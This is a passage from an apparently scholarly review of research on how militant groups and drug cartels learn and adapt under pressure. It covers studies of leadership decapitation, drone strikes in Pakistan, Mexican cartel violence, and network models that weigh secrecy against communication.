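The fullest comparison of how militant groups learn is *Aptitude for Destruction* (Jackson, Baker and colleagues, 2005), a study by the American research organization RAND. It covers the IRA, the Lebanese group Hizballah, the Indonesian network Jemaah Islamiyah, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and radical environmentalists. The study divides learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge, and a group can fail at any of these stages.

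A stable membership, good communications, contact with outside experts, a culture that tolerates experiment, and people with time to experiment all help a group through all the stages. Sustained pressure weakens most of these. It removes experienced members, makes communication dangerous, and leaves less time for anything except avoiding capture. Pressure also gives a group more reason to learn and more failures to learn from, but it takes away the means to do so.

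Money and education are not enough either. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of both, but spent years trying to make biological weapons and never produced one that worked. It did release nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people.

A second RAND study by Jackson and others, *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), looks at how groups in several conflicts got around defensive technologies such as surveillance, barriers and jamming equipment. The groups changed their habits or weapons, moved to places the technology did not cover, or attacked it directly. The IRA and the British army repeatedly adapted to each other in their contest over radio-controlled bombs. The IRA had advantages in that contest that al-Qaeda in Pakistan lacked, including specialists who stayed in their jobs for years and relatively safe territory across the Irish border.

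Decentralization has mixed effects on learning. According to Jones, the earlier RAND study credited the local autonomy of IRA units with making attacks more varied and inventive than a strict chain of command would have allowed. In her own paper, she borrows two terms from organization theory to argue that dispersal after 2001 made al-Qaeda better at exploration (trying new ideas) but worse at exploitation (refining the ideas that work and carrying them out well). Local militants, whom she calls "innovative improvisers", no longer needed approval to experiment and met people with new skills, but nobody was evaluating the results or teaching them to the next cell.

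Jones offers this as a set of hypotheses, and much of the research behind it concerns private companies, but her cases fit. Al-Qaeda published more than 10,000 pages of training material, much of it later available online, yet the Casablanca bombers still had trouble with their explosives. Jemaah Islamiyah, by contrast, learned to use explosives by working with al-Qaeda in person. Bin Laden found out that the Americans were listening to his satellite phone and used this to mislead them in 2001, but in 2004 militants in London were still talking on lines that the authorities had tapped. In one investigation, the authorities tapped more than 100 lines.

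Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones compare left-wing and right-wing militants in West Germany in the 1970s. The left-wing militants organized in hierarchies, met regularly at universities, and rarely betrayed one another under interrogation. The right-wing militants belonged to scattered networks that the police routinely infiltrated, and captured members often gave up their associates. The two movements also differed in education and ideology, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of structure.

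The political scientist Jacob Shapiro explains in *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013) why a leader can't simply order his group to be both secret and disciplined. Members' aims often differ from the leader's. Some want more violence than is politically useful, and some take the group's money. To control them, he needs reports, accounts and regular messages, all of which the authorities can intercept or capture. Without these he is safer, but he loses control of the violence and the funds. Pressure from the authorities makes each message riskier, so it pushes him to accept less control.

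Al-Qaeda's dealings with Zarqawi show that leaders can take the risk of communicating with a subordinate and still gain almost no control over him. In July 2005 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote to ask Zarqawi to stop the filmed killings of hostages and to question his attacks on Shia civilians, which were losing the movement Muslim support. American forces obtained the letter and the US government published it, which embarrassed al-Qaeda. Zarqawi kept attacking Shia civilians.

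A militant group may become more dangerous when its leadership loses control. Jemaah Islamiyah had a strict chain of command under its founder, Abdullah Sungkar. After he died in 1999, a militant minority broke with the moderate majority and carried out a series of attacks in Southeast Asia between 2000 and 2005. The organization had become both more divided and more violent, and a government that judges a campaign by how disorganized its opponents are could miss the increase in violence.

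Loidolt concludes that al-Qaeda failed to adapt to drones and surveillance because it was poor and loosely run. If that is right, a richer group with a firmer chain of command might adapt to them quite well.

### Johnson's premises against the cases

Johnson claims that insurgents score higher than the army opposing them on each of his three conditions for selection (described in the opening section). His evidence comes mainly from Iraq and Afghanistan, and it is uneven.

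He begins with variation. About 10% of the insurgents in Iraq came from other countries, and an American Air Force officer told him that foreign fighters in Afghanistan were generally more effective than local ones. American soldiers, by contrast, were armed alike and followed a common doctrine, which the insurgents could study. This is plausible, but a fighter's nationality is only loosely connected to whether he survives. The militants who acted in al-Qaeda's name after 2001 were also extremely varied, and many of them were incompetent.

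Johnson supports the second premise, that selection acts more strongly on insurgents, with a saying from biology that the rabbit runs for its life while the fox runs only for its dinner. But the traits selection favours depend largely on which insurgents die. The drone campaign in Pakistan targeted senior men with long experience because American intelligence most wanted them. Like the pursuit of the Medellín and Cali leaders, this targeting favours obscure people, who may or may not be good at fighting.

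Caution did sometimes help. In his letters, al-Yazid mentioned the security precautions of Adnan al-Shukrijumah, an operative wanted in the United States. Al-Shukrijumah outlived most of his superiors before Pakistani soldiers killed him in December 2014. His survival is consistent with selection for caution, but he is only one case and may have been lucky.

Johnson's third premise, replication, is the best supported of the three. American soldiers lost local knowledge because their tours were short and those who came back often served in a different area. Civilian contractors sometimes stayed only a few months, and many officials admitted needing several months or even a year to become proficient. The Air Force officer noticed that American units suffered fewer casualties from roadside bombs the longer they had been in the country, so each rotation removed some of the skill they had gained.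 French conscripts in Algeria in the 1950s, by contrast, stayed for 28 months after training, and some French units recruited former rebels and copied their methods.

However, the United States had ways of preserving its lessons. Johnson reports that the army's centre for recording them catalogued 6,200 observations in four years, and that every brigade in Iraq and Afghanistan had a secure website for questions and advice. An insurgent group under heavy pressure has no equivalent. The third premise also assumes that recruits can find experienced survivors and learn from them. The invasion of Afghanistan closed the places where al-Qaeda's recruits had done so, and in this case pressure cut off the copying that Johnson's argument depends on.

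He supports the argument with the broader fact that since 1945 the stronger side has become less likely than the weaker one to win wars. But he lists other possible causes, including higher morale on the weaker side and ethical limits on what democracies can do. He also acknowledges that security in Iraq improved significantly when the United States combined the 2007 troop "surge" with political and economic measures. If the insurgents had been evolving faster than the Americans for four years, they should have been at their most formidable by then. They were not, probably in part because many Sunni tribes had turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq, leaving it with fewer recruits and less protection.

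Fabius Maximus (2015), a blog on military affairs, reproduces slides, apparently by the Australian strategist David Kilcullen, proposing that insurgents mainly evolve through selection, while the forces fighting them mainly adapt on purpose. The slides make an exception for more tightly structured groups, such as the Mahdi Army, a Shia militia in Iraq. The IRA is also an exception, because its leaders could order a reorganization and carry most of it out, which al-Qaeda's leaders largely could not do after 2001. When pressure breaks a group's chain of command, it loses much of its ability to learn deliberately and has to rely more on selection.

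### What captured papers can and cannot show

Most evidence about militant groups comes from people who survived to give interviews or from officials who were pursuing them. The Abbottabad letters, by contrast, were written before anyone knew how things would turn out, and some of the writers had only weeks to live. The last of al-Yazid's letters that Loidolt cites is dated 14 April 2010, about five weeks before his death. Because the letters record the mistakes of members who died as well as the habits of those who survived, they largely avoid survivorship bias within al-Qaeda.

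The collection has other gaps. The CIA took about 470,000 files from the house and has released just over 130,000, after removing copyrighted material, duplicates, malware and anything it thought would harm national security. Roughly 25,000 of the released files are written documents, which researchers regard as the most useful. An intelligence agency might well hold back documents about successful ways of avoiding American surveillance. Loidolt points out, however, that the collection still covers many sensitive subjects, and that the titles of some withheld files suggest they had nothing to do with drones.

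The letters were also addressed to a superior, and subordinates tend to soften bad news, which makes their admissions of failure more believable. But a commander who wants more money, or an excuse for inaction, may exaggerate his difficulties. Bin Laden was also in hiding and saw only what couriers brought him, so a useful method that a local unit developed on its own might never have reached his files.

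Captured documents are still a biased source for comparing groups, because some groups leave far more of them than others. Al-Qaeda was famous, lasted for decades and kept accounts, and its captured files include a spreadsheet of two months' finances. Short-lived groups and very careful ones leave no such archive. By Shapiro's reasoning, groups that keep records have given up some security for control, so their papers probably make militants in general look more bureaucratic, and easier to catch, than they are. Captured documents can therefore show whether a particular group followed its own rules, but not what share of groups under pressure learn and what share collapse.

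## Statistical studies of arrests, killings and group survival

To find out how often pressure destroys a group, researchers have to count groups, including those that left no archive. Most of these studies examine decapitation, the killing or capture of a group's leader, because it happens on a known date and newspapers report it. The best-known studies seem to contradict each other. Jenna Jordan finds that terrorist groups collapse less often if they have lost a leader, while Bryan Price finds that losing a leader makes a group several times more likely to end. Much of the disagreement comes from which groups they included and what they compared them with.

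### Three studies of lost leaders

Jordan, a political scientist, published *When Heads Roll* in 2009 and summarized it two years later in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Can al-Qa`ida Survive Bin Ladin's Death?* The study covers 298 incidents of leadership targeting between 1945 and 2004. Of the groups that had lost a leader, 53% had collapsed, compared with 70% of the groups that never had. Counted by incident rather than by group, removing a leader succeeded only 17% of the time, according to University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads*. After losing a leader, groups under ten years old were the most likely to collapse, while those active for more than 40 years always survived. Among groups with more than 500 members, those that had lost a leader collapsed less often than those that hadn't.

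*Targeting Top Terrorists* (Price, 2012) followed 207 groups from 65 countries between 1970 and 2008. Price used a survival model to estimate the hazard, which is the chance that a group will end in a given year if it has lasted until then. Groups that had lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end, depending on how long Price assumed the effect lasted.

Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, studied 118 attempts to kill or capture insurgent leaders in guerrilla wars, comparing the 46 that succeeded with those that failed. A war was 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in a year when one failed. This is a large effect, since only about 9% of the wars ended in any given year.

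| | Jordan | Price | Johnston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 298 incidents, 1945–2004 | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008 | 118 attempts, 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 |
| Comparison | Groups that never lost a leader | Groups that had not lost a leader by that year | Failed attempts |
| Outcome | Collapse of the group | End of the group | End of the war, or government victory, in the same year |
| Estimate | 53% collapsed, against 70% | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end | 27 points likelier to end; 32 points likelier to end in government victory |

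### Why the designs disagree

A simple comparison like Jordan's can make decapitation look harmless to a group, or even helpful, when it isn't. Suppose that each year every group has a one-in-ten chance of ending and, if it survives, a one-in-ten chance of losing its leader, and that losing the leader doesn't affect its chance of ending. Out of 1,000 such groups, about 467 will lose a leader within 20 years. By then about 77% of the groups that lost a leader will have ended, against 97% of those that never did. This gap, slightly wider than the one Jordan reports, arises because a group has to survive long enough to lose a leader. Jordan also compares groups of similar age, which should remove some of the bias. Price's model addresses the bias directly by counting a group as decapitated only from the year it loses its leader.

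This can't be the whole explanation, though, because Price's raw totals also show the opposite pattern from Jordan's. In his data, 93 of the 131 groups that lost a leader had ended by 2008 (71%), compared with 44 of the 76 that did not lose one (58%). The same bias affects those totals, so the two researchers must have studied different kinds of groups.

Price left out most minor groups by normally requiring at least four attacks, one of them fatal. He explains that the standard databases include groups such as the Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at Germany's interior ministry. Such groups tend to disappear before anyone has hunted down a leader. A sample with many of them therefore contains many groups that collapsed without decapitation, which makes decapitation look less effective by comparison.

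The success rate also depends on whether a study counts incidents or groups. If a group loses five leaders and collapses after the fifth, decapitation has a 20% success rate by incident and a 100% success rate by group. Jordan's 17% is a share of incidents, some of which involved people a rank below the top. Price counts groups, considers only top leaders, and finds that 30% of the groups ended within two years of losing one.

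Price and Jordan also disagree about how long to wait for a group to end after it loses its leader. Price objects that Jordan's two-year limit is too strict, and compares it to judging chemotherapy by how the patient feels in the first weeks. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group ends ten years after its leader's death, something else may have ended it. That is fair, but Price also ran a version of the analysis that counted the loss only in the year it happened, and the risk of a group ending still rose, so at least part of the effect seems to be prompt.

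A more serious problem is that governments may catch leaders mainly when the government is already winning, or may catch mainly incompetent ones. Price considers a version of this selection argument, in which "bad" groups get their leaders caught and then fail for the same underlying reason. To test it, he looked at leaders who died of illness or in accidents, which can happen to any group. Those groups were also 2.5 times as likely to end. This suggests that losing a leader itself makes a group more likely to end, but the result rests on 11 cases and narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance.

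Johnston's comparison with failed attempts best addresses this problem, because luck often decides whether an attempt works. In 1916 agents working for the American general John Pershing poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. Johnston found that successes and failures happened in similar settings in most respects, including the country's wealth, type of government and terrain. But none of those measures captures how skilled the insurgents were. Good security makes a leader more likely to escape an attempt and the group more likely to last, so part of the 27 points could reflect differences that existed beforehand.

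The method of attack could also bias the estimate. Raids and sweeps removed the leader 64% of the time, and bombs only 29%. Raids usually need troops near the target, so they may be more common where the government is already strong. But adjusting for the type of attempt barely changes Johnston's estimate, from 27 to 29 percentage points.

The failed attempts in Johnston's data put a small amount of pressure on insurgents without eliminating the target. If such pressure strengthened insurgents, governments should do worse in years with a failed attempt than in similar years with no attempt. Johnston estimates that a failed attempt lowers the government's chance of victory by about two percentage points, which he can't distinguish from zero. But he measures the outcome in the same year, and insurgents who became more careful after a narrow escape might not benefit until later.

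Jordan also objects that Johnston's study stops in 2003, before the largest targeting campaigns, and omits lower-ranking leaders, whom the United States also targets. Her other objection is that it covers insurgencies, where the top leader may matter more than in terrorist groups. She is right that the results may not carry over to the long campaign against al-Qaeda, but they are still evidence against the broad claim that decapitation never works.

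### Old groups, large groups and religious groups

Despite their differences, Jordan and Price agree that losing a leader does less damage to older groups. Price estimates that the loss multiplies a group's hazard of ending by e^(2.17 − 0.073*t*), where *t* is the group's age in years. The multiplier is about 8.8 for a new group, 4.2 after ten years and 2.0 after twenty. Price writes that the loss may have no effect after about twenty years. He is presumably allowing for the margin of error, because his formula still implies a doubled risk at that age. Jordan finds a similar threshold: among groups aged 20 to 30, those that had lost a leader collapsed about 20% less often than those that hadn't.

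The studies disagree about how a group's size and religion affect its survival after losing a leader. Price divided groups into four brackets by membership and found that size made no difference. He also found that religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist ones to end after losing a leader, while Jordan finds religious groups especially resistant. Price's result on religion depends on only 19 religious groups that had ended, 16 of them after losing a leader. Neither size nor religion is a sound basis for predicting how a particular group will respond.

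Jordan argues in *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (2014) that older and larger groups withstand the loss of leaders because they tend to develop a bureaucracy, with rules and a line of succession, and because some also have support from the surrounding community, which supplies money, recruits and hiding places. Hamas has both, and it won the Palestinian elections in 2006 after Israel killed two of its top leaders in 2004. Its leadership has survived 81 targeting incidents, according to an NDU Press review (2023) of Jordan's later book. That book draws on more than 1,000 decapitations against 180 groups, according to a roundtable in Texas National Security Review (2021).

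Jordan argues that bureaucratic groups withstand decapitation best, which fits poorly with the view that pressure produces loose, leaderless networks. Their clerks and deputies leave the paper trail that Shapiro's trade-off between secrecy and control would predict. Jordan adds that a group can be bureaucratic at the top and decentralized below, as Hamas is. Johnston doubts that decapitation decentralizes groups at all, and notes that there is little evidence that decentralized groups survive better. Jordan partly agrees. In her case studies, groups that were already decentralized coped well with losing a leader, but she thinks a group that decentralizes in response may end up weaker.

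### Drone strikes in Pakistan

The American drone campaign in Pakistan gave researchers many strikes in one place against a few known groups. They reached opposite-sounding conclusions here too.

Asfandyar Mir, in *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018), argues that the US drone campaign badly damaged al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban once the United States had detailed knowledge of the local population and could act on intelligence quickly. The strikes killed experienced militants, but he attributes much of the damage to the fear of being targeted next, which stopped militants from travelling, communicating and training as they had before. In a later study, Mir and Dylan Moore found that the drone programme was associated with about 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the affected area.

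In *The Wane of Command* (2021), Anouk Rigterink compares strikes that killed a terrorist leader with strikes that missed. Groups carried out more attacks after a hit than after a miss. The difference was statistically significant in three of the following six months, when groups carried out 48% to 70% more attacks. She also examines infighting, splits and the kinds of attack that followed, and concludes that new leaders struggled to control their men, as Shapiro's argument predicts.

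Both findings can be true because the studies measure different effects. Mir and Moore compare places and periods with and without the drone programme, so their estimate includes the effect of constant surveillance on everyone in the area. Rigterink compares strikes that killed a militant leader with strikes that missed. Militants were under surveillance in both cases, so this comparison excludes any general effect of the drones. A campaign could therefore reduce attacks overall even though each leader's death temporarily increased them.

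Johnston uses a design similar to Rigterink's but finds fewer attacks after a successful decapitation. His result depends on his statistical controls. His simplest model shows no clear effect on the number of attacks, but when he adjusts for region and type of attempt, the estimate becomes a drop of about half. He also counts attacks over a whole year of a war, so the annual total could hide a few violent months after the leader's death. Some of his wars ended in the year the leader fell, whereas Rigterink's groups had not been defeated when she counted their attacks.

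In both cases, attacks can rise without the group becoming more capable. If Rigterink's explanation is right, the leadership has become less capable, because it can no longer choose when its members use violence and against whom.

### Violence, splintering and new routes in Mexico

Mexico began a military campaign against its drug cartels in December 2006 and made capturing their leaders a priority. Gabriela Calderón and colleagues, in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (2015), compared municipalities where the authorities had captured or killed a cartel leader with similar ones where they had not. Drug-related killings rose, mostly in the first six months. Murders among the general population also rose and stayed high for longer. When the authorities removed a lieutenant instead of a leader, violence increased only in places important for transport.

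These two increases may have different causes. A fight over succession would explain a burst of killings among traffickers. The longer rise in other murders fits a breakdown of discipline, in which local gunmen no longer answer to anyone and turn to robbery and extortion. If so, losing a leader damaged the cartel as an organization but made it more harmful to the people living near it.

Comparisons between municipalities can mislead because soldiers go where trouble is developing, and violence might have risen there anyway. Melissa Dell's *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War* (2015) addresses this problem by using close mayoral elections. The campaign was the policy of the National Action Party (PAN), whose mayors were more willing to cooperate with it. Dell compared towns where a PAN candidate had narrowly won with towns where one had narrowly lost, since these towns should have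 been alike in other ways. Drug-related violence rose substantially where the PAN had won.

Dell's evidence suggests that crackdowns weakened local traffickers and that rivals then moved in. Such replacement can leave the number and skill of traffickers in a town roughly unchanged while the murder rate rises.

She also tracked where the drugs went next. She treated Mexico's roads as a network in which traffickers take the cheapest route to the American border, and assumed that a PAN victory in a town raised the cost of using the roads through it. The model then predicted which other towns would acquire a trafficking route. In those towns, the value of the drugs that authorities confiscated rose by nearly a fifth, and violence increased. Traffickers had clearly adjusted, but changing routes did not require better methods, and they could return to the old roads if enforcement there eased.

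The number of groups has also grown. Jane Esberg, working with the International Crisis Group, used reports on blogs that cover the drug war to count armed criminal groups in Mexico, and found 76 in 2010 and 205 in 2020. Some of the increase may reflect better coverage by the blogs, and smaller groups also had reason to publicize their names to frighten rivals. Still, the growth is too large to dismiss, and it resembles what happened in Colombia after the fall of the Medellín and Cali cartels.

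### Does a shrinking gap between attacks show learning?

None of the studies so far measures learning directly. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues (who did not write the Darwinian argument about insurgents) came closer in *Pattern in Escalations in Insurgent and Terrorist Activity* (2011). Factory managers have long known that the time needed to build an aircraft falls steadily as workers build more of them. Johnson and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the dates of fatal attacks in Iraq, Afghanistan and elsewhere, and found that the intervals often followed the formula

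T_n = T_1 × n^(−b)

Here T_1 is the first interval between attacks, T_n is the interval before the *n*th attack, and *b* measures how quickly attacks speed up. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the interval at *n* = 25 is 100 divided by the square root of 25, or 20 days. If *b* is zero, the pace is constant, and if *b* is negative, the attacks slow down.

The value of *b* varied widely between provinces. Johnson and colleagues interpret *b* as the result of a race between the insurgents and the army, much like Kenney's competitive adaptation. They call the insurgents the Red Queen, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place. When the insurgents adapt faster than the army, the time between attacks shrinks.

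Aaron Clauset and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch proposed a simpler explanation in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (2012). Using records of terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2008, they also found that groups attack more often as they gain experience, but they attributed this to growth, because attacks bring in recruits who then carry out more attacks. In the example above, the interval would drop from 100 days to 20 if the group became five times as large and each member remained as active and skilled as before.

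The number of people killed per attack can help separate the two explanations, because it should rise as a group gains skill but not as it gains members. Clauset and Gleditsch found that it did not rise with a group's size or experience. Larger and older groups killed more people because they attacked more often. This favours growth over learning, though not decisively, because a group might learn to plan faster or avoid arrest without trying to kill more people each time.

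Another difficulty with Neil Johnson's curves is that they follow provinces as well as named groups. Several groups may operate in one province, and when a new one arrives, the interval between attacks shrinks even though no group has learned anything. More army patrols can also shorten the interval by giving insurgents more targets.

Price's data contain another possible sign of adaptation. Groups that faced rival terrorist groups were 39% less likely to end than those that didn't. Some organization theorists would expect this because they think competition forces organizations to learn. But as Price points out, rivals may also protect one another by distracting the state, in which case the groups survive because the police have too many targets.

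### How selection can make groups look tougher with age

Price and Jordan both find that losing a leader does less damage to older groups, and Jordan attributes this to the bureaucracy that groups develop over time. The same pattern could also arise if groups did not change at all as they aged.

Suppose that half of 100 new groups depend entirely on their leader and end if they lose him, while the other half have deputies ready and always survive the loss. Each year the police catch one in ten leaders of each kind of group, and nothing else ends a group. The leader-dependent groups gradually disappear, much as the careless ones did in the opening section's example of 100 trafficking groups.

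| Age of the groups | Leader-dependent | With deputies | Share of captures that end a group | Share of all groups ending in the coming year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 50 | 50 | 50% | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 17.4 | 50 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 years | 6.1 | 50 | 11% | 1.1% |

After ten years, the effect of catching a leader has fallen by about half, and after twenty it is small, which roughly matches Price's estimates. The numbers here are invented, so the match proves nothing about real groups, but it shows that this pattern alone can't establish that groups grow more resilient with age. The death rate in the last column falls for the same reason.

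In general, if each group's risk stays constant, the average risk falls each year by roughly the variance of the risk among the surviving groups. In the example, half the groups start with an annual risk of 10% and half with none, so the average is 5% and the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. The average should therefore fall by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, and it falls from 5% to 4.74%. If every group had the same risk, the variance would be zero and the death rate would not fall.

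Each group ends only once, so it is very hard to tell from the dates when groups ended whether a group's risk of ending changed over its lifetime. But a group can lose several leaders, and a researcher could compare its response to the first loss with its response to later ones. Price's data include 204 killings and captures of leaders across 131 groups, so at least 73 involved a group that had already lost a leader. A group that had learned should name a successor sooner or resume its attacks faster after a later loss, whereas selection alone would leave its response unchanged. Hamas, with 81 incidents, would be an obvious place to start, although one unusually well-supported group could not settle the question.

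Comparing groups founded in different decades offers another test. Selection among existing groups does not help a later group survive unless its founders come from the survivors or copy them. If groups founded in the 2000s survived to a given age more often than groups founded in the 1970s, that would suggest that methods of survival had spread. The researcher would have to allow for the large changes in policing over those decades.

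### Effects that the data can and cannot measure

Pressure most reliably harms a group's internal workings. Young terrorist groups that lose their leader don't last as long, and leaders who take over while their group is under pressure have trouble controlling its members. Price estimates that groups end at a rate about 50% higher in a country roughly 2.7 times as rich. He assumes that richer countries have better-equipped police, although wealth could shorten a group's life in other ways.

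Pressure does not reliably reduce attacks or violence, and both can rise for months after a leader's death. The Mexican studies also give no reason to think that removing a cartel's leader reduces the total flow of drugs. Dell's results suggest that much of the traffic moves to other roads.

These studies also measure outcomes in ways that can miss groups that survive by hiding. Price counts a group as dead after two years without an attack, and Johnston counts a war as over when violence falls below a threshold. If a group reacted to its leader's capture by hiding successfully for two years, Price's data would record it as dead and treat the capture as a success for decapitation. Price acknowledges that groups may stay quiet for years while they plan or regroup.

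The data also don't show what happens to a group's members after it ends. Dissolved groups often supply the founders of new ones, but no large dataset traces which groups descend from which. Attacks are also hard to attribute to particular groups. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer's study of how deadly terrorist groups are could account for only slightly more than half of the deaths in the period it covered. Trafficking groups' activities are even harder to attribute, since most leave no public trace unless something goes wrong.

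The most useful missing figure is how much effort the authorities put into each capture. If a group's members are becoming harder to catch, the police should need more hours of surveillance or more raids to find each one. Johnston's count of attempts comes closest to this figure, because a falling success rate would suggest that leaders were getting better at escaping. Attempts and successes both became more frequent around 2000. But governments also put far more money and technology into the hunt after the attacks of September 2001, and nobody has published a measure of that effort that would allow a fair comparison between decades.

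## Models of covert networks and simulated enforcement

In a model, researchers can change the amount of enforcement and hold everything else fixed. This lets them examine how a group would have fared if the police had made half as many arrests, which historical records can't show. But researchers must also decide how the group responds to enforcement, and some of the best-known results follow almost directly from that decision.

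These models represent each person as a node and each working contact between two people as a link. The path length between two people is the smallest number of links a message must cross to get from one to the other. If Ana works with Ben and Ben works with Carla, but Ana and Carla don't work with each other, the path length between them is 2.

### Communication against secrecy

Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers (2009), in *The influence of secrecy on the communication structure of covert networks*, look for the pattern of links that best balances coordination against the risk of exposure. They score each network on two measures, whose formulas appear in Chuang and D'Orsogna (2019), *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization*. The communication measure is

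I = n(n − 1) / (sum of all path lengths)

where *n* is the number of people and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each direction. This is simply one divided by the average path length. It equals 1 when everyone knows everyone else, and it falls as messages take longer routes.

The secrecy measure is

S = sum over all members of (α_i × u_i)

Here α_i is the chance that person *i* is the one the authorities find, and u_i is the share of the group that stays hidden afterwards. If *i* has d_i contacts and the authorities detect each of those links with probability *p*, then u_i is (n − 1 − p × d_i)/n on average. The overall score is I × S, so a group that can't communicate at all, or can't hide at all, scores zero. Multiplying the two comes from bargaining theory and gives both aims equal weight.

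This example uses a group of five people and assumes that the authorities are equally likely to find any of them and detect every link of the person they find. In a star, one central person knows the other four, who don't know each other. Four pairs have a path length of 1 and six pairs have a path length of 2, so the average is 1.6 and I is 0.625. Finding the centre exposes everyone, while finding anyone else exposes only that person and the centre, which leaves 60% of the group hidden. The average hidden share over all five people is 0.48, and multiplying it by I gives 0.30.

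In a ring, each person knows two neighbours. Communication is slightly better than in the star, but finding any one person exposes three of the five. In a fully connected group, communication is perfect, but finding one person exposes everyone.

The results change if central people are easier to find. According to the notes to *R/secrecy.R*, a program that calculates these measures, equal odds of discovery suit the initial phase of an operation, but later the authorities are more likely to discover central people than others. Lindelauf and colleagues represent this by making each person's chance of discovery proportional to one plus their number of contacts. In the star, the central person's chance rises from 20% to 38%.

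| Five people | Communication | Secrecy, equal odds | Product | Secrecy, centre easier to find | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.625 | 0.480 | 0.300 | 0.369 | 0.231 |
| Ring | 0.667 | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
| Fully connected | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The star network scores higher than the ring when every member is equally likely to be found. When central members are easier to find, the ring scores highest of all 21 ways to connect five people. This result is the formal argument that targeting central figures favours decentralization.

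A ring is weaker for larger groups, because messages have to travel a long way round it. With nine or more people, a star outscores a plain ring even when the star's centre is easier to find. With 25 people, the ring scores 0.135 and the star 0.315. Linking the star's 24 outer members in 12 pairs raises its score to 0.347. When exposure depends on position, Lindelauf and colleagues find that the best structure is a reinforced ring or a wheel, and a wheel still has someone at its hub. So the structures that score best in the model are small cells with some cross-links, rather than networks with no centre.

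Part of that advantage comes from the way the model handles detection. It assumes that the authorities always find exactly one person, so linking two outer members makes them more likely to be found and the central person less likely. In the 25-person example, pairing the outer members cuts the central person's chance of discovery from 34% to 26%. In practice, the extra contacts would probably also raise the chance that the police find anyone at all.

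### How groups respond to more surveillance

Better surveillance can favour centralization. If everyone in a group of five is equally likely to be found and the authorities detect 20% of links, the fully connected group scores 0.64, the ring 0.48 and the star 0.46. At 50% detection all three score 0.40, and at 80% they score 0.16, 0.32 and 0.34 respectively. As detection improves, the group does better with fewer links, and a star connects five people with only four. In this model, opponents should become more centralized as a government gets better at tapping calls, but less centralized as it gets better at finding leaders.

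The example also shows a limit to the strong claim that pressure improves an adversary. No structure's score rises when *p* rises, so the best score a group can reach must fall or stay the same. Here it drops from 0.64 to 0.34. A group that was already using its best structure can adapt perfectly and still end up worse off. Surveillance could leave a group with a higher score than before only if the group had been badly organized beforehand.

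Enders and Su (2007), in *Rational Terrorists and Optimal Network Structure*, apply a similar trade-off to American policy after September 2001, when the Patriot Act gave the authorities more freedom to attack terrorist networks directly. They argue that rational terrorists will reorganize to be harder to penetrate, and they use their model to predict how this will change the type, complexity and success rate of attacks. A group with fewer links can share less information, which matters most for attacks that need many people to act together. The simpler attacks on soft targets after 2001 fit this idea, but al-Qaeda had also lost its training camps, which alone could explain them.

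In a model described by Chuang and D'Orsogna, the capture of any member of a fully connected cell exposes the whole cell. The number of members the cell can have before detection becomes likely is proportional to 1/*p*², where *p* is the chance of detecting a link. If the authorities double *p*, that limit falls to a quarter of its former value, for example from 40 members to ten.

These calculations assume that somebody chooses the structure for the good of the whole group. *Network Externalities and the Structure of Terror Networks* (Enders and Jindapon, 2010) compares a network whose leadership sets the level of contact with a loose network whose members each choose for themselves. The loose network does worse, because a link can help or endanger people who had no say in it. Pressure that destroys the leadership may therefore remove the only people with a reason to keep everyone's contacts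 at a safe level.

Real groups don't always optimize their networks, either. Chuang and D'Orsogna describe a study of the cells behind attacks in Southeast Asia and Madrid, which became denser as the attacks approached and did little to rearrange themselves for secrecy. The study suggests that groups that feel safe concentrate on the attack, and change their links only when threatened with detection. By contrast, *Understanding Terrorist Network Topologies and Their Resilience Against Disruption* finds that networks balancing secrecy and communication withstand the loss of their best-connected members well, and cites the Bali bombers and a heroin ring in New York as examples. But a network can have a secretive shape without anyone designing it, for instance because its members recruited only relatives and old friends.

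### A cannabis network that repairs itself

Lindelauf and colleagues compare finished structures and don't model how a group gets from one to another. *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot, 2014) simulates that process using Dutch police data. According to Public Safety Canada's research summary *Organized Crime* (2016), Duijn and colleagues combined two sets of police data, one of them arrest records, to reconstruct a network active in several criminal markets. They then kept only the people involved in growing cannabis and sorted them by role.

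The simulation removed people based on either their social capital, meaning their position in the web of contacts, or their human capital, meaning skills or roles that the business needed. Many roles were common and easy to refill. The better human-capital targets were coordinators, owners of "growshops" and specialists.

After each removal, the people who had dealt with the missing person look for a replacement through their own contacts. Duijn and colleagues tried several rules for this search, such as preferring well-connected candidates, preferring socially close ones, or choosing at random. The average path length fell after the removals, so information and goods had fewer steps to travel. Duijn and colleagues conclude that criminal networks may become "stronger" after targeted attacks. They also find that the more efficient network is less secure because its members are more exposed,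 and that successful disruption therefore takes a long time.

A five-person example shows how efficiency and exposure can rise together. Suppose A, B, C, D and E form a line in which each person knows only the next one. The police arrest C, B makes contact with D, and a recruit joins through B, who already has the most contacts. The group still has five people and four links. Under the version of the measures that treats central people as easier to find, communication rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and secrecy falls from 0.46 to 0.43. Their product rises slightly, from 0.231 to 0.239.

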